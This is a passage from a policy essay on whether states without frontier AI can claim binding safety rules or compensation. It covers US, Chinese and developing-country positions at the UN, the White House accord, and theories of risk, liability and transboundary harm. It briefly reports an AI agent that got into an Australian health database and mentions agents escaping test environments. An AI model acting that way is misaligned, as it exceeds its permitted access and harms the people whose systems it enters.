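Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins in AI "wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says some Americans who want faster AI development think that losing this lead would threaten their country's position as a superpower. People who believe this could easily come to see safety rules as a security risk.

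The best precedent for that view is biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning them, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had already shut its own programme down. In 2001 the American government rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that inspections would endanger national security and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats. AI may be a harder case because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, an evaluator with deep access learns how the developer works, and a detailed report of how an agent escaped its test environment might help someone attack the next one. If an open country obeys a standard and a secretive one only pretends to, the standard could leave everybody less safe.

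Most of this is an argument against foreign inspectors, but a standard does not require them. Congress could require certain tests before release and leave an American agency to check them. In June 2026 Trump already ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute.

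Foreign inspection can also be limited. The United States has let international inspectors into its chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but only on condition that no sample leaves the country for analysis. An AI inspector could similarly run agreed tests on the developer's own machines and take away only the results. Rivals can also share some information. The United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents in September 2026, which they would hardly have done if every exchange about safety helped the other side win.

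The security argument therefore justifies refusing to give foreigners a model or the methods behind it. It is a weak objection to a duty to test, and a weaker one to a duty to warn another country that an agent has broken into its systems. But if the exposed states rely on the host's own agency, they have to trust a government that, by their own argument, has too little reason to supervise strictly.

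### Slow, unskilled or captured

In India, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". The slow pace of international agreements gives his view some support. The 1997 rivers convention took 17 years to come into force, and UN discussions on regulating AI weapons have slipped to 2028, according to a newspaper report cited in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). A safety standard that took as long as the convention would describe systems that developers had stopped using years earlier.

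Lovelace's fear of authoritarian influence also has some basis. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, including those whose governments don't answer to voters. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. Under authoritarian influence, a body with power over safety tests could demand user monitoring or censorship in the name of safety.

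The scientific panel is poor evidence for this fear. It has two American and two Chinese members, and the UN chose the panel's 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Lovelace complained that the selection was not transparent, and Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member. Those objections are reasons to choose members differently, but they don't show that no international body could do the job.

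An international body can give leading states a larger role than they have in the General Assembly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves seats on its governing board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would guarantee the United States a place and bring in the people who understand the systems. It would also leave Kenya with less influence, so the design that best answers the American objection gives the exposed states less of what they want.

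States could also manage with very few institutions. The GCSP article describes national rules that are already converging. South Korea and China apply closer scrutiny to models trained with around 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and New York's law gives them about 72 hours to do so. If enough states adopted the same threshold, tests and deadline, they would have most of a common standard without a global regulator. This arrangement is weak because any of those states could repeal its part.

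### The White House accord

The American alternative arrived six days after the Security Council meeting. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical threats;
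- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but they carry no penalties, and the signatories left open who will choose the auditors and what standards the auditors will apply. They also did not agree on a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. They did acknowledge that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law.

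The accord compares well on speed with anything the UN has produced. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promises would also help people abroad if the companies kept them. One is to ensure that models do not get into technical systems in unexpected ways, as happened with the Australian database.

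The accord has weaknesses as a reply to the exposed states, though. Foreign governments have no part in it and no right to be told if a company quietly drops a control. The accord is also hard to reconcile with Kratsios's own defence of sovereignty. He told the Council that the people's representatives would legislate, but the president and six companies agreed on measures that Congress had not enacted. Letting a company pick its own auditor and help write the auditor's standards also raises the same worry about capture that American officials have about the UN.

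### China: global rules by consensus

China's diplomats say nearly the opposite about the UN. At the September meeting, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global AI governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures, CNews reports. He also said technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

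Yet sovereignty is as prominent in the Chinese position as in the American one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out five principles for governing AI, listing sovereign equality first and support for the UN as the main channel third. In December 2024, Fu told the Council that China opposed "imposing on others" rules made elsewhere (China Daily, 2024). In 2026 he proposed a system based on consensus, which at the UN normally means that no member formally objects. On that reading, China supports global rules but keeps the power to block any it dislikes.

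### No obligation without consent

China and the United States disagree about the UN, but neither accepts that other states may bind it against its will. International law largely supports them. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If all 117 states that voted for the scientific panel signed a treaty on frontier AI, it would not bind the United States. Small states depend on this rule too, because without it the United States and China could agree on AI rules between themselves and impose them on everyone else.

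The classic authority for the sovereignty objection is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks drowned. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when he came ashore in Constantinople, and France objected that no rule of international law allowed it to. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey did not need a rule permitting the prosecution. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, so nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. Lawyers have drawn from this the maxim that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid, and no treaty forbids the United States from letting a company train a dangerous model.

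The usual reply is that treaties are only one source of law. *Customary law* arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds them without a signature. The judges in the *Lotus* case counted generally accepted usages among the expressions of a state's will. The United States can hardly deny that custom binds states, because it never ratified the Vienna Convention and can rely on the rule in Article 34 only as custom. The duty of prevention is also customary, so the United States already owes other states some care, whether or not it signs an AI treaty.

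A duty to take reasonable care does not specify which tests a developer must run, at what threshold, or who may check the results. Customary law could in principle become more detailed, but only through the practice of states, including those whose interests the rule specially affects. A custom about training frontier models seems unlikely to form without the two countries where nearly all the training happens. A state can also exempt itself from a custom by objecting clearly and consistently while it is forming, and American officials have been objecting very clearly.

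Consent is therefore the strongest of these arguments. The territorial argument fails once the harm crosses a border, and the other two mostly concern how to design inspections and institutions. Under the consent argument, a leading state still owes the general duty of care, but exposed states need its agreement to turn that duty into a detailed binding standard and cannot impose one by outvoting it. Mexico similarly got its water through a treaty in which the United States denied owing any.

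The *Lotus* case leaves states without frontier AI one other option, which is to apply their own laws to foreign conduct that harms them. Turkey, the state that had suffered the harm, won the case. The judges let it apply Turkish law to a foreign officer's carelessness on a foreign ship because the effects were felt on a Turkish one. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions at sea, but states still apply their laws to some conduct abroad that does damage at home. In practice, Turkey could enforce its law only because the officer had come ashore. An AI company similarly comes within a country's reach when it sells its products there, so rules on market access can apply to a developer whose own government has not agreed to any binding standards.

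## A third view: access to AI comes first

Some resistance to binding safety standards comes from countries the standards would protect. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Many speakers from Africa, Asia and Latin America feared that their countries would miss out on the technology or have no say in its rules.

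### What governments said at the UN

Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, stated this view most fully at the Security Council meeting on 23 September. Some executives and researchers had called for companies to "pace" the frontier, meaning to slow development of the most capable models. Dar took the idea seriously but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports him saying that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back.

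Dar accepted much of the case for safety. He said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so a handful of companies or governments could not decide alone how to manage them. He also agreed that competition was driving a race that nobody could win safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). He wanted guardrails that every country helped negotiate at the UN. In November Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, added that measures taken in the name of technological security must not block other countries' access, according to *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish news report.

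Pakistan has long experience of other countries restricting its access to technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear sales to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan never joined the treaty and now depends on China for its power reactors. The suppliers would answer that Pakistan went on to build a bomb, as they had feared.

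President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for more than the Call for Control does. He urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI, which would bind the states that ratified it. But governments could use a convention to guarantee access as easily as to require safety tests.

Other leaders mainly wanted a say in the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every state should have a chance to shape them. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in them, although his country had signed the Call. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards that others had designed, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Bangladesh's prime minister,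 Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

Developing countries took this position before the accidents of 2026. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up its scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Iraq's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked for equitable access and the full inclusion of developing countries in governing AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

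Nigeria, Argentina and India took positions further from the Call. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," though he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models, as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

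India and Argentina seem to want more of the AI industry in their own countries, so strict rules for developers might one day restrict them too. Argentina could even become a source of cross-border risk. If a company in Buenos Aires ran an agent that damaged networks in Chile, limited liability might let it avoid paying for much of the harm.

### The Second Committee vote

In November the access view appeared to win a vote at the UN. The General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the global dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, 72news.ru reports. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft opposes letting a small group of countries and companies monopolise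 AI, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses.

The vote was 79 to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes, relaying a UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure may be a mix-up, because EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade resolution that the committee approved at about the same time. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026.

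Brazil, China and India voted for the draft. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay opposed it. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries had resisted on technology sharing and development aid. According to EconoTimes, they gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada called its objections mainly procedural.

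The procedural complaint has some support outside the Western group. Mexico voted for the draft but asked members to respect the mandates that the panel and the dialogue already had. Zambia, which wanted more inclusion than the draft would deliver, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many states put access first. In 2024, more than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, with American support. Access as a general aim has far more support than the Russian draft had. The 79 states also did not reject safety standards, since the draft did not require a choice between safety and access.

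### How safety rules could shut countries out

Safety rules can be hard on small developers because testing has large fixed costs. Suppose a standard requires tests and an outside audit costing $20 million for each model. This would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $2 billion on training a model. A start-up in Lagos with a training budget of $5 million would have to spend four times that budget on the tests and audit. The rule would protect the companies that are already ahead, and poorer countries would have to keep buying from them.

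A second worry concerns *open models*, whose developers publish the trained files so that anyone can run and adapt them. In September 2025, Nigeria's government released N-ATLaS, a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Its developers made it by further training a small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Training a comparable model from scratch would have cost far more.

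Strict safety rules could end the supply of such models even if they never mention openness. In Paris, companies promised to include ways to interrupt their systems. A developer can interrupt a model on its own servers but not a copy on a computer in Abuja, and whoever holds the copy can remove the safeguards. If the promise became a legal requirement for every model, developers might have to stop publishing their models' files.

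A threshold like the one in South Korea and China, around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, would remove much of this problem. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that a model learns from. The small Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. A standard at that level would not have applied to either the Lagos start-up or N-ATLaS. It would still cover the strongest future open models, which could do the most to narrow the gap between poor and rich countries and would also be the hardest to recall if they proved dangerous.

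Dar's warning about gatekeeping also has a recent precedent in AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration, citing national security, announced limits on the number of advanced AI chips that most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. The rule supports Pakistan's suspicion of security measures, but the United States wrote it alone. An international standard that protected access might make importing countries less vulnerable to another American rule like this one.

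### A certain loss against a disputed one

Supporters of access also argue that exclusion is already happening, while experts still disagree about loss of control. The potential gains are considerable. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times, the International Monetary Fund said AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade under the right circumstances. The World Bank was much more optimistic, suggesting that developing countries could achieve a century's development in ten years if they acted quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. A country without them will miss most of the gain whatever happens to safety rules, so opponents of standards cannot blame the standards for the whole loss.

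The cost of a standard depends mainly on how long it delays new models. Suppose the 4% gain builds up evenly, by 0.4% of output a year. If testing delayed every model by a month, output would be about 0.03% lower each year, or a third of 1% of one year's output over the decade. Suppose also that an accident would cost the region a tenth of a year's output. Testing would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an accident during the decade by more than about 3.3 percentage points. Testing that delayed models by a year would have to lower it by about 40 points.

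On these numbers, somebody who puts the chance of the accident at 1% should oppose even a month of testing, while somebody who puts it at 10% might accept a month but could not justify a year. If the accident would instead cost a full year's output, the required reduction in its probability falls to about a third of a percentage point for a month of testing and four points for a year. A government that puts access first can therefore still have good reason to support short tests, even though the loss from delay is certain and the loss from an accident is disputed.

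Poorer countries may also suffer more from the same accident. In 2022 a criminal gang attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, the president declared a national emergency, and Costa Rica relied on help from countries including the United States and Spain. The attack did not involve a loss of control over an AI system, and Costa Rica is richer than most developing countries. A poorer state might have fewer technicians to restore its systems, and foreign help could be scarce if an AI system were attacking many countries at once.

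The states behind the Call partly anticipated the access objection when they asked for oversight "without widening the gap", but they do not say who will pay. In July UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. According to Dawn's *Don’t let AI shape humanity’s future*, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said it was "crystal clear" that the fund would be created, but she named no amount. Rich signatories of the Call could make their promise more convincing by paying into the fund. Until they do, Pakistan has reason to doubt that safety and access will arrive together.

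### One claimant or several

States without frontier AI are all exposed to its risks, but they do not all make the same claim. Norway launched the Call and later voted against the Russian draft. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, while Nigeria's vice president spoke of paranoia. Pakistan and Nigeria together have about 500 million people, roughly as many as the 20 countries behind the Call, so those 20 governments can hardly speak for all the exposed states.

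This weakens the claim most as a political demand, because the United States can ignore 20 governments more easily than 150. A legal claim is less vulnerable. If the United States owes a duty of care to the countries that its laboratories endanger, it owes that duty to each of them separately, so Nigeria cannot waive the duty owed to Kenya.

The moral claim has a different problem, because nobody can provide this kind of safety to one country at a time. If a laboratory in California postpones a training run to satisfy Kenya, Nigerians wait for the new model too. Nigeria could then object to the delay on the same grounds that Kenya objects to the risk, since neither had a say in what was imposed on it. A minority of exposed states can fairly insist on incident reports and short tests, which place little burden on the others, but it would need much wider agreement to demand a long halt on everyone's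 behalf.

Many governments have taken no clear position, and their silence is hard to interpret. Some may lack the expertise to judge the danger. Others may be worried but keep quiet because they depend on American loans or military protection. Counting the silent states as either opponents or supporters of the Call would be a mistake.

Mottley's demand that every state have a chance to shape the rules probably comes closest to a position most non-frontier states could share. It would give Kenya and Nigeria the same right to be heard, but it would not guarantee strict standards, because a majority might prefer weak rules and earlier access to better models.

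## Whether exposure to a risk gives a right to rules or only to compensation

Even if Kenya, Nigeria and every other exposed state agreed on the rules they wanted, the United States could still ask why being at risk entitles them to rules. People put each other at risk all the time without permission. A driver might kill a pedestrian, and someone who lights a gas stove might burn down the flat next door. If everyone had a right not to be put at risk, nobody could drive or cook without the consent of everyone nearby. Moral philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*.

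Robert Nozick believed in very strong individual rights. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he accepted that it is wrong to burn down a neighbour's house, but could not say how small the chance of burning it down must be before taking that chance is permissible.

Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to rescue a right against risk. The first is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's right, but small risks can add up. If the threshold were a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and developers carried out 100 training runs just below it, no run would violate a right, although the combined risk would be about 1%. The second is to let people infringe the right if they pay compensation. For the training run in the first section, with an expected harm abroad of $1.5 billion, that would be about 19 cents for each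 person outside the United States, probably less than it would cost to send. Holm concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to such a right unless someone can explain how much risk matters morally.

An exposed state therefore has to show what makes frontier AI different from traffic.

### Risks that nobody returns

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that a victim has a right to compensation for harm from a *non-reciprocal risk*, one greater in degree and different in kind from any that the victim imposes in return. On his view, people must put up with the risks they all impose on each other, such as those of ordinary driving. Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so one pilot owes the other nothing for a collision unless he was careless. But if a plane crashes into a house, its pilot owes the family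 inside compensation even if he was careful, because the family did not endanger him.

Fletcher's main example is the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher*. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke into an old shaft and flooded the neighbouring mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay for the damage. Fletcher thinks the two risks would have cancelled out if the neighbour had also kept a reservoir.

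A state that uses frontier AI but builds none is like the family in the house. A criminal in Nairobi can use a chatbot to defraud someone in California, but a Californian can do the same to a Kenyan, so the risks of using AI are roughly reciprocal. The risk that a system escapes during training or testing is not reciprocal, because Kenya has no laboratory that could endanger California in the same way. The United States and China are like the two aircraft. By this test they can ask little of each other beyond ordinary care, although so far they have mostly negotiated with each other.

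The American government could reply that other countries also endanger Americans, for example by keeping poultry in conditions that could start a flu pandemic. Fletcher allows the risks from pets, children and friends to offset one another, but he gives no method for comparing the risk of a flu pandemic with the risk from AI. If the chance of losing control of an AI system is very small, the reply has some force.

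The remedy is a more serious difficulty for the exposed states. Fletcher denies that victims of a non-reciprocal risk are entitled to stop the activity, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others. The mill owner could keep his reservoir as long as he paid for the damage. The test that best fits the exposed states therefore entitles them to compensation but not to binding safety rules.

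Fletcher treats unreasonable risks differently. In one of his examples, a man honks his horn in dense fog and accidentally lures a tug aground. The man had an excuse, because he could not have known that the captain was waiting for that signal. But Fletcher says that anyone would have wanted to stop the honking if there had been time. The same distinction could apply to AI. If the externality model is right, a self-interested host leaves in place some risk whose expected harm, counting harm abroad, exceeds the burden of removing it. Exposed states could fairly demand rules against that risk, and compensation for accidents that happen despite the rules.

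### Consent and shared benefits

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's test and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity.

This changes the result for some accidents. If a Kenyan bank connects an American model to its payment system and the model fails, the bank's claim is weak unless the developer misled it, because the bank could have avoided the risk and took it for profit. Australians have a stronger claim over the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian database of health statistics. They could perhaps have protected the database better, but they had not chosen to deal with the agent and gained nothing from its intrusion.

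A country that uses frontier AI does not thereby consent to all its dangers, though a leading state might also argue that it does. A passenger who boards a flight accepts the risk that her plane will crash, but not the risk that another plane will fall on her house. Kenya could ban every American model and still be almost as exposed to a runaway system, so its use of those models is poor evidence that it accepts the risk of training new ones.

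Shared benefit is a better justification. Nearly everyone gains from road transport, so most people would accept its risks even if nobody asked them. The same could be true of AI if its benefits spread widely enough, though it is doubtful that this extends to the risk of a catastrophe that would strike every country. Even if most people benefit, the question remains of what happens to those who are harmed. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) asks what people owe to those who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from risky but highly beneficial activities. He starts from contractualism, the theory that right conduct follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. A Kenyan might have no good reason to reject a principle that allows useful AI at a modest risk, but might have a very good reason to reject it if it also left victims without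 compensation.

### A say for everyone affected

None of this gives exposed states the say in the rules that many of them asked for at the UN. They would have that say under the *all-affected principle*, which is that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

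The obvious version of the principle is circular, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until someone has made it. Whoever sets the agenda can also keep outsiders' concerns off it. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. Under this version, Kenyans have a claim to be heard even if Congress never debates safety rules for laboratories, because it could have adopted rules that protected them.

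Goodin accepts the implication that, ideally, everyone in the world would vote on everything. He concedes that such a democracy may be politically impossible and, given how little people care about distant strangers, perhaps even undesirable for now. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that his broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then fails at its original purpose of settling who should decide things together. In a worldwide vote, Americans would have about 4% of the votes on American laboratories, and Kenyans would have an even smaller share of the votes on Kenyan farms.

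One way to limit the problem is to weight each person's vote in proportion to how strongly the decision affects them, a rule Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. Safety rules for American laboratories would affect American jobs and profits most, but Americans would have to be, on average, about 23 times as affected as foreigners to hold half the votes. They might be for a rule about office software, but almost certainly not for a rule meant to prevent a disaster that could kill anyone anywhere.

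*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for giving people a say in decisions that affect them do not specify clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. In Nozick's example, four men propose to a woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. An exposed state needs to point to something worse than being affected, such as a threat to its people's lives.

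Goodin argues that because future generations cannot vote, democracy owes them "equivalent protections", in the form of limits on what today's majorities may do. His argument may extend to foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. The United States would then owe them some firm limit on the dangers that its voters may impose on them. This is probably the best moral argument for binding standards, but Congress could satisfy it by passing a strict law of its own, because a right to protection does not include a right to write the rules.

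### Agreement first or payment afterwards

A 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, two American lawyers, separates the question of who has a right from the question of how the law protects it. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take or damage something without first agreeing a price with its owner. Under a *liability rule*, a person may go ahead without agreement but must pay whatever a court decides the damage is worth. Either side of a dispute can hold the right, and either rule can protect it, so there are four combinations.

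| Who holds the right | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed states, to be safe | The host needs their agreement before dangerous work begins | The host may allow the work but must see that victims are paid |
| The host, to develop AI | Exposed states must buy restraint at a price the host accepts | Exposed states may impose restraint but must pay the host a price that a tribunal sets |

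An Arizona court ordered something like the bottom right-hand combination in 1972. A property company had built a retirement community near an existing cattle feedlot, and the smell was unbearable. The court made the feedlot move but ordered the property company to cover the cost, because the company had brought the residents there. Kenyans did nothing comparable to expose themselves to AI risk, so the case for making them pay is weaker.

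Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they restrain. If the law bars a man with epilepsy from driving, which nearly everyone else may do, the people who become safer should compensate him for the disadvantage. But Nozick limited this to ordinary activities that matter in most people's lives, and explicitly excluded unusual manufacturing processes. Training a frontier model is more like an unusual manufacturing process. So on both Fletcher's view and Nozick's, Washington should bear the cost of reasonable precautions, although exposed states might still offer to share it to get an agreement.

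A strict property rule for the exposed states would bring back paralysis. Suppose 190 governments each had a veto over a training run, and each was 99% likely to agree. If they decided independently, the chance of unanimous agreement would be only about 15%, and any government could hold out for a higher price. Binding standards are more moderate because a developer that meets them may proceed without asking anyone's permission.

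A liability rule avoids giving every exposed state a veto. But Nozick argued that if any harm were allowed as long as its victims were compensated, people would live in fear, and those who were frightened but never hurt would receive nothing. An AI developer may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

### What a developer could pay for

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion on the stock market. Most of that value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster would destroy, so victims might be able to collect only $50 billion from its cash, property and insurance. The developer could pay everyone in full if one of its agents shut down hospitals in three countries and did $1 billion of damage, but if an agent did $2 trillion of damage around the world, victims would recover only 2.5% of their losses.

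Liability also does less to prevent the larger accident. Because the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the accident costs them $500 million on average. So they would refuse to pay $1 billion for a safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though it would prevent $2 billion of expected harm.

The American government could make up the difference. Two trillion dollars is more than a quarter of what it spends in a year, and it could probably borrow the money if the accident left its own economy intact. An ordinary insurer could not, because insurance relies on accidents happening separately. Suppose 100 ports each have a 1% chance every year of a $1 billion accident. If the accidents are independent, a fund of $5 billion will be too small in only about one year in 2,000. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that a single runaway agent disables all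 100 ports together, the average loss is the same, but the fund will cover only a twentieth of the damage.

Harm is harder to repair when it happens in many places at once. Engineers can restore one port within weeks, but there may be too few of them to restore 100 at the same time. Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of repairable harm on a scale beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Deaths cannot be repaired at all, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. A ban on risking irreparable harm is more plausible if it covers only risks that are both non-reciprocal and large enough to overwhelm every country that might help. A ban that ignored probability would also forbid flying, since plane crashes kill people.

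### Lessons from vaccines and reactors

Tran examines several compensation schemes from other dangerous industries, which have had to decide who pays when the responsible company can't. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. The programmes also worked in war zones and in countries with weak courts, where an ordinary lawsuit would have been hopeless. An AI fund built the same way could pay a clinic in a poor country without making it sue in California.

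Nuclear power is the closer comparison, because its accidents are rare, enormous and able to cross borders. The Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, makes the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and directs all claims to that operator. According to Tran, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, then at least €500 million from national funds and at least €300 million from member states together. That adds up to at least €1.5 billion, whereas compensation after the Fukushima accident ran to tens of billions of euros. If an AI scheme added public money in the same proportions to the developer's $50 billion, it would have about $107 billion, enough to cover about 5% of the losses from the $2 trillion accident.

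Tran draws four possible elements for AI from these schemes: liability without fault, pooled funds, a single party responsible for claims, and international risk-sharing. Each has drawbacks. A reactor has one operator, but an AI product may pass from an American developer through several companies to a small firm that couldn't pay for a disaster. This is less of a problem if a system escapes during training or testing, because the developer is then clearly the operator. Public money could also let companies keep their profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Tran finds state support easier to justify where governments are closely involved in the activity or benefit from it directly. Nuclear countries also argued over whether states with few or no reactors should help pay for accidents at other countries' reactors, and Kenya would have good reason to refuse to help pay for accidents caused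 by other countries' AI.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, spent 28 years on the general version of this problem. Pemmaraju, who led the later part of the work, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the first rapporteur on the subject wanted to regulate dangerous activities without prohibiting them. The second rapporteur initially proposed that the state where an accident began should be strictly liable. After critics objected that the activities were lawful, he moved this no-fault liability to the operator and left the state answerable for failures of due diligence.

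The Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss recommend that each state ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims of hazardous activities on its territory, including victims abroad. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. Where appropriate, the industry should have a common fund, and if these measures are not enough, the state should make sure more money is available. The state should also warn other countries promptly after an accident and give foreign victims the same access to its courts as its own citizens.

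For AI, this would mean that the United States required developers to carry insurance and found extra money when the insurance ran out. But the principles only set out what states "should" do, they specify no amounts, and the General Assembly merely took note of them. None of the four layers of control in the White House accord deals with compensation.

### Why liability might still be the better demand

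The best argument for liability is that nobody has to agree on technical standards. Governments may not know which tests would catch a dangerous system. Under liability, the developer decides how to prevent accidents and pays if it fails, so it has a reason to use what it knows about its own systems. It doesn't have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors, and patients in Nigeria don't have to wait for officials to approve a new model. The Soviet Union paid Canada after its satellite Cosmos 954 came down there, without the two countries having to agree on how to build a satellite.

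This argument is strong for accidents that a developer could pay for. The states behind the Call for Control could have asked for compensation as well as testing, and compensation might have been easier to get.

Liability still requires some rules in advance. A victim must be able to show which system did the damage, so developers have to keep records of what their agents do and disclose serious incidents. They also have to prove that they carry enough insurance. These requirements are binding too, but they are much easier to agree on than a test for loss of control.

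Compensation cannot replace safety standards for accidents that are too large to pay for or impossible to repair, so exposed states have a moral claim to binding rules on AI that could cause them. The claim doesn't extend to AI in general, because courts can order compensation for harms such as a hospital chatbot giving a patient bad advice.

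## What the law of transboundary harm requires

The duty of prevention is the legal counterpart to the moral claim to binding rules. Lawyers have assembled this duty from court cases, two UN declarations and a set of draft articles that states never turned into a treaty.

### The smelter at Trail

In the mid-1920s the company that ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, raised its smokestacks to 409 feet to disperse smoke that Canadian farmers had complained about. But the wind carried the smoke down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where the sulphur dioxide scorched crops and damaged forests. By 1930 the plant was releasing about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. The company offered to pay the American farmers or buy their land, but Washington law barred foreigners from owning it.

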